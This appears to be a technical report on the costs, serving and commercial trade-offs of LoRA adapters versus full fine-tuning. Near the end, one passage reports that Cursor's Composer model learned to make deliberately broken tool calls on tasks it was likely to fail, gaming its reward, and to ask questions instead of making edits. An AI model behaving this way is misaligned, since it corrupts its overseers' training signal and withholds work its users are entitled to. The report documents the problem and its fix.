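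Luo and colleagues trace the problem to the prompts on which training measures the change in the model's outputs. The usual KL penalty in GRPO limits this change on prompts from the new task. They prove that a small change on prompts from an old task limits the loss on that task, but a small change on new prompts guarantees this only if the two tasks are similar. The robot tasks all used the same arm and the same kinds of action, which may be why they interfered so little.

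Their remedy, CPO, discourages later training from changing the weights that moved most on earlier tasks. It needs no old data, and it raised the final average to 67.3%, only 2.4 points below the average of the scores measured right after training on each task. This protection can preserve earlier learning without a separate adapter for each update, but the developer still can't remove one update without affecting the others.

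## What each kind of update costs to train and serve

Training an adapter takes much less memory than full fine-tuning, but the larger saving can come afterwards, when one server runs many adapters on a single copy of the base model. That saving depends mainly on how much traffic each adapter gets.

### Memory during training

Full fine-tuning with Adam stores four values for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient, and two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares. In 32-bit numbers each value takes 4 bytes, so training needs 16 bytes per weight. Biderman and colleagues calculate that a model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 112 GB before it processes any text. Lion, an optimizer that keeps only one running average, reduces this to 84 GB.

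A frozen weight needs no gradient and no running averages. In the LoRA example from the same calculation, 7 billion frozen weights take 2 bytes each and 70 million adapter parameters take 16 bytes each, for a total of 15.1 GB. Part of this saving comes from the number format, since the total would be 29 GB if the frozen weights took 4 bytes each instead of 2. Rank has a smaller effect, as a rank-256 adapter with 640 million parameters would need about 10 GB, bringing the total to 24 GB.

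Developers can also reduce the memory each GPU needs by splitting the weights, gradients and averages among several GPUs. With eight GPUs, full fine-tuning takes 14 GB on each for the 7-billion-parameter model and 140 GB on each for a 70-billion-parameter model. The GPUs in these experiments had 80 GB, so only the smaller model would fit. LoRA reduces the larger model's requirement to 18.9 GB per GPU. Its memory saving therefore matters most to a developer with few GPUs or a very large model. Storing the frozen weights at lower precision saves more memory. Li and colleagues cite work that used this method to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU.

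These calculations leave out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps from the forward pass to compute gradients. LoRA also needs most of them, because gradients have to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters. Activation memory grows with batch size and text length. When Biderman and colleagues measured peak memory on eight H100 GPUs, LoRA used about 40% less than full fine-tuning with small batches but only about 15% less with large ones.

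According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many GPUs as generating text with the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than generation. So a developer who can run a model can often train an adapter for it on similar hardware.

### Arithmetic and measured speed

LoRA also needs less arithmetic, because it skips one of the three large multiplications in each training step. For a weight matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning does the following for each token:

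1. It multiplies the input by W to get the output, which takes N² multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each).
2. It multiplies the error signal by the transpose of W to pass it back to the previous layer, which takes another N².
3. It computes the gradient for every entry of W, which takes another N².

The total is 3N². LoRA still needs the first two steps, because the input and the error signal have to pass through W. It skips the third, since W is frozen. For A and B, which have NR entries each at rank R, it does all three, and this adds 3NR for each matrix. The total is 2N² + 6NR, so the ratio of LoRA to full fine-tuning is:

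(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

For a width of 4096, LoRA at rank 16 uses 67% as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning. This rises to 70% at rank 64 and 79% at rank 256. The saving disappears at a rank of about 683, a sixth of the width.

Thinking Machines points out that the derivation omits the arithmetic of attention, in which the model compares each position with earlier ones. This arithmetic involves no weight matrix, so it takes the same amount of compute with both methods, and the ratio moves closer to 1 as texts get longer. The saving also shrinks if the developer discards activations to save memory and recomputes them later, because this repeats the forward pass. At low rank, the ratio then rises from two-thirds to about three-quarters.

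LoRA trained more slowly than full fine-tuning in measurements that Biderman and colleagues published in 2024, despite doing fewer operations. At the same batch size, it processed about 15% fewer tokens per second, and higher ranks were slower, especially rank 512. If a low-rank adapter did two-thirds of the arithmetic per token and processed 85% as many tokens per second, the GPUs were completing operations at less than 60% of their rate in full fine-tuning. Multiplying by thin matrices gives a GPU too little work at once to keep it fully busy, and LoRA also has to write and read extra intermediate results.

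Biderman and colleagues used a public library without optimizing it, so better software could reduce or reverse the difference. They also compared the methods at a fixed batch size. A developer could use the memory that LoRA frees to train on larger batches, although LoRA tolerates them less well than full fine-tuning does. The two-thirds figure is best read as what efficient software could achieve on short texts.

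In reinforcement learning (RL), the trained weights also have to reach the server that generates answers, often after every update. For a model with 8 billion weights, a dense update is 16 GB, while a rank-16 adapter is under 0.1 GB. bayesiansapien's *MinT* (2026), a summary of a paper on a system for training and serving adapters, reports that sending only the adapter made a measured RL step 18.3 times shorter. If that figure covers the whole step, moving the full weights had taken about 95% of the time. A training system that already moved weights efficiently would speed up much less.

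### How one server runs many adapters

To generate each token, a language model server has to read every weight from GPU memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore batch requests, so that reading the weights once produces a token for every request in the batch. Requests for two dense variants of a model can't be batched this way, because any weight may differ between them.

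Requests for different adapters can share most of the work. For request i, the output of a layer is:

yᵢ = Wxᵢ + s · Bᵢ(Aᵢxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input from that request, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the matrices of the request's adapter, and s is LoRA's scaling factor. The server computes Wxᵢ for the whole batch in one large multiplication, then adds a small correction for each request.

If the server computed these corrections one at a time, most of the GPU would sit idle. Punica, a 2023 research system, solved this with a GPU program that gathers the right matrices for each request and computes the corrections together. S-LoRA built on that design and added better memory management. According to alivedise's *Multi-LoRA Serving and Adapter Management*, S-LoRA keeps idle adapters in main memory and copies them to the GPU when a request needs them.

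On the GPU, the adapters share memory with the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for each conversation so far. S-LoRA divides this memory into pages, each holding a list of numbers as long as the model's width. A cache entry fits one page, as does each row of A and each column of B when the weight matrix being adapted is square, so the server can reuse any free page for either purpose without leaving gaps.

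In tests, S-LoRA served 2,000 adapters on one 80 GB GPU. The comparison system stored a full merged model for each adapter and ran out of memory beyond five, roughly the expected limit for 14 GB models. S-LoRA also processed four times as many requests per second at a comparable load. These tests compared S-LoRA with separate merged models, so they don't measure how much slower an adapter is than the base model alone.

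A server can also load all its adapters in advance. neuron-science's *Multi-LoRA Serving* describes this as the simpler option, with no loading delay, but the developer has to know the full set beforehand and GPU memory limits its size. Loading on demand removes both limits but adds a delay when a request needs an adapter that is not on the GPU. The delay should be short for small adapters. At 25 GB per second, a plausible rate between main memory and a GPU, a rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 milliseconds to copy, while a dense variant takes over 600 milliseconds.

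Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now support batches with many adapters, though not every kind of adapter. Morris and colleagues found that vLLM supported only standard LoRA of rank 4 or higher, so it could not run their 13-parameter adapters directly. During RL they merged each update into the weights before generating answers. This made the sampling model differ slightly from the training model, and they had to correct for the mismatch. Very small adapters therefore save storage but may not be cheaper to serve with standard software.

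### One hundred variants of an 8-billion-parameter model

A company with 100 customers who each need their own version of Llama-3.1-8B would have to store 1.6 TB of fully fine-tuned models, at 16 GB each in 16-bit numbers. A rank-16 adapter on every layer has about 44 million parameters, estimated from Thinking Machines' count for rank 256, and takes up 88 MB. The company could instead store 100 adapters in 8.8 GB, plus 16 GB for one copy of the base model.

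The last column of the table shows how much data the server must read to generate one more token for each of 32 requests when each request uses a different variant.

| Kind of update | One variant | 100 variants, with any shared base | Weights read for 32 different variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 0.09 GB | 25 GB | 19 GB |
| Rank 64 | 0.35 GB | 51 GB | 27 GB |
| Rank 256 | 1.4 GB | 156 GB | 61 GB |
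| Dense | 16 GB | 1,600 GB | 512 GB |

All the rank-16 adapters fit on one 80 GB GPU, leaving 55 GB for conversations. The dense variants would need 25 of these GPUs, each holding four variants with 16 GB free. Compressing each dense difference to one bit per weight, as described earlier, would reduce the total from 1.6 TB to about 116 GB, including the base, but the server would need software that can apply the differences without merging them into the base.

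Rank affects speed mostly through the amount of data the server has to read. An adapter of rank R adds 2R/N to the arithmetic for a matrix of width N, which is under 1% at rank 16 and 12.5% at rank 256 when the width is 4096. But the server has to read the matrices of every adapter in use. For 32 requests that each use a different adapter, it reads about 18% more weights than for the base model alone at rank 16, 70% more at rank 64 and nearly four times as many at rank 256. An H100 reads roughly 3.3 TB per second, so the minimum time per token rises from about 5 milliseconds for the base model to 6 at rank 16 and 18 at rank 256. If all 32 requests use the same adapter, the difference is small at any of these ranks.

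These are lower limits that assume ideal software and leave out the key-value cache. They are consistent with NVIDIA's general advice that higher ranks use more memory and compute in both training and serving, and that rank 8 is a good starting point for many tasks. Fireworks AI also reports in its documentation that unmerged adapters slow a server down more as simultaneous requests increase, while the number of adapters loaded has little effect. The server doesn't read idle adapters, although they do take up space.

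*Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, gives measurements for a newer mixture-of-experts model, GPT-OSS 20B. With multiple adapters and 16 concurrent requests on one H200 GPU, the model took 1.05 seconds to produce the first token and then generated 26 tokens per second, before AWS and the vLLM developers optimized the software. These figures include the base model's work, so the adapters account for only part of the time.

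Adapters for mixture-of-experts models can also be large. Baseten's rank-64 adapter for an 80-billion-parameter model would take up about 18 GB in 16-bit numbers. One hundred such adapters would take up 1.8 TB, which is more than the dense variants in the example above but much less than 100 full copies of the same model, at 160 GB each.

### When sharing saves little

The company in the example saves money because most of its customers use only a fraction of a GPU. Let uᵢ be the number of GPUs that variant i would keep fully busy, and c the extra time that unmerged adapters take. If each dense variant runs on its own GPUs, the two arrangements need approximately:

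dense or merged: ⌈u₁⌉ + ⌈u₂⌉ + … + ⌈uₙ⌉

shared: ⌈(1 + c)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole GPU. Suppose c is 0.2. If each of 100 variants uses 1% of a GPU, separate deployments need 100 GPUs and a shared deployment needs two. If each variant fills exactly one GPU, separate deployments still need 100, but a shared deployment needs 120. A busy variant already has enough requests for full batches, so combining its traffic with that of other variants saves no GPUs and adds the overhead of running adapters unmerged.

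A developer who serves only one variant can merge the adapter into the base model, as Fireworks AI recommends. The merged model costs the same to run as one with a dense update, so the savings are limited to training. A developer with many adapters can merge the few busiest and serve the rest from a shared base model. dLoRA, a research system from 2024, automatically decides whether to merge for each batch.

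Merging can also let a model run in less memory. Fireworks AI doesn't allow separate adapters on deployments that store weights in 8 or 4 bits, so the shared base has to use 16-bit weights. For a single merged adapter, it adds the update to the 16-bit weights and then converts them to 8 bits, which halves the memory they need. Its base models also often use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Customized models may lack this unless the developer provides a suitable draft model. Some of the speed difference that users notice between a base model and an adapter may therefore come from lower-precision weights and speculative decoding, not from the adapter's extra computation.

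### List prices

Companies that sell training usually charge per million tokens processed. In June, Together AI charged $2.90 for LoRA and $3.20 for full fine-tuning for supervised training on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters, according to *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026* (2026) by CostBench, a price tracker. These figures may have changed, since Together AI's documentation now also describes separate rates for each model. Fireworks AI charged twice as much for full fine-tuning as for LoRA in July, according to Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026).

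Whether LoRA saves money also depends on how much training it needs. The next table gives the break-even point, which is how many tokens LoRA can train on for each token of full fine-tuning before it becomes more expensive.

| Basis for the comparison | LoRA's cost per token, relative to full fine-tuning | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at rank 16 | 67% | 1.5 |
| Arithmetic at rank 256 | 79% | 1.3 |
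| GPU time measured in 2024 | 118% | 0.85 |
| Together AI's prices, June 2026 | 91% | 1.1 |
| Fireworks AI's prices, July 2026 | 50% | 2.0 |

For instruction tuning on datasets where both methods learn equally fast, LoRA takes fewer resources by every measure except the GPU time from 2024. Where LoRA needs at least four times as much training, as it did at rank 256 on the mathematics instructions and on raw code, it takes more resources in every row. The difference between the two companies' prices shows that customers don't necessarily get the theoretical saving of a third.

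By November 2026, Fireworks AI listed one training price per model, covering both low-rank updates and full fine-tuning. One million training tokens cost $4.10 for Qwen 3.8 27B and $32.55 for Kimi K3. Developers who wanted to run their own training program on dedicated hardware paid $8 an hour for an H100.

Thinking Machines sells adapter training through its Tinker service, with separate prices for reading prompts, generating text and training (*Models & Pricing*). Beam (2026) reports that the training price for Qwen3-8B rose from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens on 17 July, and that generation prices rose by about half, which for this model means from $0.40 to about $0.60. At the new prices, four passes through the 73 million tokens of code instructions would cost about $128. An RL run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $190 for generation and $140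 for training, not counting the prompts. Generation costs the same whichever weights the developer trains, so LoRA can reduce only the training cost, which is the smaller of the two.

Fireworks AI charges the same hourly rate for a GPU whether it serves a merged model or a base with adapters. At the November price, an H100 costs about $5,840 for a month of continuous use. Fireworks AI's *Cost structure*, from July 2026, allows up to 100 adapters on one deployment, so a full deployment on one H100 would cost about $58 a month per adapter. One hundred merged models with an H100 each would cost $584,000 a month if they ran all the time. By default, however, Fireworks AI shuts a deployment down after an hour without requests, so a merged model used briefly once a day would cost at least $8 a day, or $240 a month. The first user each day would have to wait for it to start.

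A provider can also spread the cost of a shared base model over all its customers and charge only for tokens. Fireworks AI's *Choose the plan that's right for you* shows that in May 2024 the company served customers' adapters this way at the same price as the base model. According to its July 2026 documentation, adapters required a dedicated deployment, but by November the company had reintroduced per-token billing for adapters on some base models, as a preview available on request. A developer with one rarely used adapter benefits from sharing only if the provider offers per-token billing, because on a dedicated deployment no other adapter would use the same copy of the base model.

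### Replacing the base model

An adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained on. If a new base has a different width, the matrices don't fit. If the dimensions match but the weights differ, the software may load the adapter without an error, but the adapter's changes were learned for the old weights. Fireworks AI warns users to pair each adapter with the exact base used in training, because a provider's copy of a model may differ from the public version.

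Training services can retire base models quickly. Beam reports that Tinker, which launched in October 2025, had retired all its original models by June 2026, including the Llama 3 family. Developers using those models had to move to another base within eight months to keep training on the service.

The training itself may be inexpensive. At $0.44 per million tokens, retraining 100 adapters on 10 million tokens each would cost $440. With 292 million tokens each, as in four passes through the code instructions, it would cost about $12,800. Trying five learning rates for every adapter would multiply either figure by five. The developer also has to keep all the training data and test each new adapter, which could easily cost more than the GPU time. If each adapter depends on the ones before it, the developer has to retrain them in order rather than in parallel.

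Dense updates have the same problem, since a weight difference is also specific to one base. The cost of switching to a new base therefore depends more on the number of separate updates than on the training method. A developer who has merged a year of updates into one model can train the new base once on all the collected data, while one who needs 100 independent variants has to train all 100 again with either method.

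Developers can postpone retraining their adapters by keeping the old base in service for existing adapters and using the new one for later updates. With two 8-billion-parameter models, this takes 32 GB of memory instead of 16 GB. It also splits traffic into two sets of batches, which reduces the benefit of sharing a base. It makes sense to test the new base without adapters before retraining them all, because it may already handle some tasks well enough.

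## Which updates developers have commercial reason to choose

Whether a developer gains more from adapters or from dense updates depends mostly on how many versions of a model it runs. A company with one flagship model can merge every update into the weights, so small, separate updates save it little. A platform that hosts versions for hundreds of customers saves a lot by running them on one shared base. A phone has room for only one large model, so a device maker that wants task-specific versions can hardly avoid adapters.

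### One flagship model for all users

A merged adapter costs the same to serve as a dense update, so the developer can choose between them on quality and training cost alone.

The best-documented large examples use full fine-tuning. According to Kazakov and Javat, DeepSeek used it throughout for its reasoning model R1. They also write that leading laboratories default to it, but R1 is the only example they cite. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have disclosed whether updates to their flagship models change every weight.

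Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, described its method in more detail in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor first continued pretraining the model on mostly code, then updated all of its weights using RL on simulated coding sessions.

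Adapters do worst in continued pretraining, and a deficit from that stage would probably persist through later training. In a smaller test, Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same RL run. The copies with lower loss before RL earned higher rewards after it.

The investment firm Sequoia Capital reports another argument from Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI. A model's weights have finite capacity, so devoting all of it to software engineering should make the model better at that task and cheaper to run. On this view, some forgetting is useful. A dense update can overwrite abilities that Cursor's users don't need, while an adapter leaves the weights that encode them frozen. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't rest on a measurement.

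### How large a quality gap would matter

Small gains can be valuable when the lead changes often. Epoch AI, a research organization, counted 17 changes of leader on its index of AI capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, so a training method that delays a release by one week uses up about a seventh of that lead.

Cursor's results suggest roughly how large a deficit would change a model's ranking. On CursorBench, the company's own test based on its engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, so training added 25.3 points. The table shows what Composer 2 would have scored if an adapter had achieved only part of that gain, and where it would have ranked among the other companies' models in the comparison.

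| Share of the gain achieved | CursorBench score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.3% | Second, behind GPT-5.4 |
| 98% | 60.8% | Second |
| 90% | 58.8% | Third |
| 80% | 56.2% | Fifth |
| 40% | 46.1% | Sixth |

In experiments by Biderman and colleagues, rank-256 adapters achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's gain when trained on mathematics instructions, but only about 40% in continued pretraining on mathematical web pages. Those figures come from a model with 7 billion weights, so they can't predict the result for Kimi K2.5. They show why the choice between adapters and full fine-tuning could matter a lot for Cursor's first training stage and very little for a stage in which the two perform almost equally well.

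Other factors can change scores more than a well-chosen adapter would. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when run with Cursor's software and 73.0% in Moonshot AI's own report. A developer might therefore gain more from better tools and instructions than from switching to dense updates, although a rival could make both improvements. Price also matters. Composer 2 trailed GPT-5.4 by 2.6 points, but Cursor promotes it partly on its lower cost per task.

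### Whether RL removes the need for dense updates

The reply to the competitive argument starts from evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) needs little capacity. If a rank-1 adapter can match full fine-tuning in RL, the developer of a flagship model loses no quality by using one for that stage. But most of this evidence comes from math problems with automatically checked answers.

Cursor's rewards also cover coding style, communication and poor use of tools, and penalize long sessions based on the number of tokens, tool calls and turns. The total reward can take many values, so each answer can provide more than 1 bit. This alone should not fill an adapter, because at 10 bits per answer, a million answers would provide 10 million bits, which 5 million parameters could store at 2 bits each.

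A more serious doubt is whether small adapters can learn new solutions. They may be enough for RL because RL often just makes existing solutions more likely. But Cursor found that the model's best result from several attempts improved along with its average, which suggests that the model learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve before. Nobody has published a test of whether an adapter could do the same at this scale.

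Even if it could, the saving would be limited to training. Fully fine-tuning a model the size of Kimi K2.5 with Adam takes about 17 TB of memory before the model processes any text, while the frozen weights alone take about 2 TB. This difference matters a lot to a company that does only RL, but less to one that already has enough GPUs for dense continued pretraining.

### Replacing a model every few hours

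Dense updates can be replaced nearly as quickly as adapters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

In a comparison with real users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. An adapter that achieved 90% of the first gain would have made edits about 2.05% more likely to stay. That shortfall matters little if the next release can make it up, but more if it recurs in every release. Jackson and colleagues say that rewards from users are noisy and require large batches. This may favor dense updates, since LoRA's performance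 fell more than full fine-tuning's at large batch sizes in supervised experiments.

Sending the new weights to the servers takes little of the five hours. During Composer 2's RL run, Cursor sent only the differences from the previous version. The model has a trillion weights, but the differences compressed to a few gigabytes.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why such files can be small. During RL on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each update changed more than 99% of the 32-bit weights that the optimizer keeps, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the 16-bit copies that the server uses, because the other changes were too small to survive rounding. Sending only the changed values and their positions gave the server exactly the same model and made the transfer 60 to 101 times smaller after compression, on models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

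At those ratios, a 16 GB dense update shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.27 GB, about two to three times the size of a rank-16 adapter. This saving applies to each step separately. By the tenth step, roughly a quarter of the changed positions in a typical matrix had not changed before, so the total difference from the starting model kept spreading to more weights. Small differences between steps therefore make a dense model easy to deliver, but they don't make its updates separable.

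### Platforms with many customers' versions

A platform has a different reason to care about the size of an update, because each customer may use only a fraction of a GPU. According to a May 2026 version of its documentation, Thinking Machines' Tinker service offers LoRA but not full fine-tuning, for models from 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters. Customers can download the trained weights and run them elsewhere.

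Thinking Machines released its model Inkling in July 2026 and made it available for fine-tuning on Tinker. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is focusing on customization instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. A company with that strategy has less to lose from a small quality gap and has a commercial interest in the finding that LoRA usually matches full fine-tuning.

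Microsoft also uses LoRA, according to its Foundry guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. Fireworks AI and Together AI sell both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so their customers can pay for full fine-tuning when they expect it to do better.

OpenAI is withdrawing from this market. *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum, quotes an email telling existing customers that they can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, according to its *Deprecations* page. This rule would make sense if the fine-tuned models were adapters on a shared base, but OpenAI could set the same rule for fully fine-tuned models, and it does not appear to have disclosed which method it uses.

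Microsoft, by contrast, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers in February 2026. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reported that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. If 500 customers used 2 trillion tokens in a year, each would average about 127 tokens per second, including input tokens. That rate would probably leave a dedicated server idle much of the time, so these customers would benefit from sharing servers.

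The quality gap at which a customer should pay for a dense model depends on what mistakes cost:

g = C / (n × v)

Here C is the extra monthly cost of a dedicated deployment, n is the number of tasks per month, and v is the cost of one failed task. The result, g, is how much higher the dense model's success rate must be to cover C. At Fireworks AI's November 2026 price, C is about $5,780 for a customer who moves from an H100 shared by 100 adapters to a dedicated one.

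| Tasks per month | Failure costs $0.10 | Failure costs $1 | Failure costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Never pays | 58 points | 5.8 points |
| 100,000 | 58 points | 5.8 points | 0.6 points |

For a customer with 100,000 tasks a month and failures that cost $1 each, a fully fine-tuned model's success rate would have to be 5.8 percentage points higher than an adapter's to justify its extra cost. In instruction tuning, the best scores of rank-256 adapters and full fine-tuning differed by less than one point, so an adapter is the better choice for this customer. Baseten reached a similar conclusion from its clinical-notes test and suggests rank 8 or 16 for production systems.

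If failures cost $10 each, a gap of 0.6 points would justify the dense model, but a customer would struggle to measure it. If both models succeed on about 90% of tasks, it takes around 20,000 test tasks per model to distinguish that gap from chance.

A customer running a million tasks a month, with 1,000 generated tokens per task, averages about 380 tokens per second, which could fill a GPU. The customer would then need its own deployment with either method, so a reliable quality gain from full fine-tuning would be worth having if it covered the extra training cost.

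### Add-ons for phones and computers

Apple offered adapters to outside developers in 2025. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists LoRA fine-tuning among the features of a software framework that lets apps use the language model built into Apple's devices. The apps share one base model of about 3 billion parameters, and each can add its own adapter.

Each adapter takes about 160 MB, according to *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple's guide to its training software. A dense copy of the model would take 1.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, so ten apps would need 15 GB for dense copies or 1.6 GB for adapters. Few users would accept the larger downloads for a gain of a few points, so most apps would more likely go without a customized model.

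Developers also had to train a new adapter whenever Apple changed the base model, and keep several versions available for users who had not updated. Apple advised developers to try better prompts first, or to let the model call external tools.

Apple has since ended the program, and its training software does not work with version 27 or later of its operating systems. A reply to a developer who already used adapters, in the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, confirms that support has ended but gives no reason.

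One possible reason is that the base models have changed. Apple now has a second, larger on-device model with 20 billion parameters. It keeps the full model in flash storage and loads a small set of experts into memory for each request, which gives it some task-specific behavior without separate add-ons. Developers might have had to train adapters for two very different models. The smaller model has also improved, so fewer apps need an adapter. In Apple's tests, human graders preferred its answers to those of the 2025 version on 45.6% of prompts and preferred the older version on 23.3%.

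Apple still uses adapters for its own features. Its image model has adapters for changing the perspective of a photo, editing by touch and personalizing pictures. That model runs on Apple's servers, where the company controls both the base model and the adapters and can retrain them together.

### Demand for updates that developers can remove

An adapter's owner can switch it off without affecting the base model, but companies seldom present this as the reason to use one. Thinking Machines leaves it out of its list of operational advantages, which all concern more efficient serving, training and file transfer. Apple's list also omits it, recommending adapters for expert knowledge, a consistent style or policy, higher accuracy and faster answers.

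Developers of a single model can already undo a bad release by returning to a saved version. Removing one update is less useful when a fault develops gradually. During real-time training, Cursor's model Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. At another point, it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues corrected both problems by changing the reward calculation. Deleting a single update would have left the faulty incentive in place.

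Separate updates are more valuable when customers don't want to share what a model learns from their data. Composer's real-time training combines feedback from many users in one set of weights. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organizations, though Jackson and colleagues do not say whether these would use adapters. A separate dense model would isolate an organization's data as well as an adapter would, but each copy of a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 TB in 16-bit numbers, or 200 TB for 100 organizations. Even a company that prefers dense updates for its flagship would therefore have a strong reason to use adapters for these versions.

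Developers would have a stronger reason to train a separate adapter for each customer if a contract or law required them to remove one customer's influence on request. Suppose the customer's data entered a shared model a month ago and the developer has released a new version every five hours since. The developer would have to go back to the version before that data and repeat about 144 training cycles without it. Many of the later rewards would also come from users' reactions to versions that no longer exist. If the developer had used the customer's data only to train that customer's own adapter, it could remove the data's influence by deleting one file.
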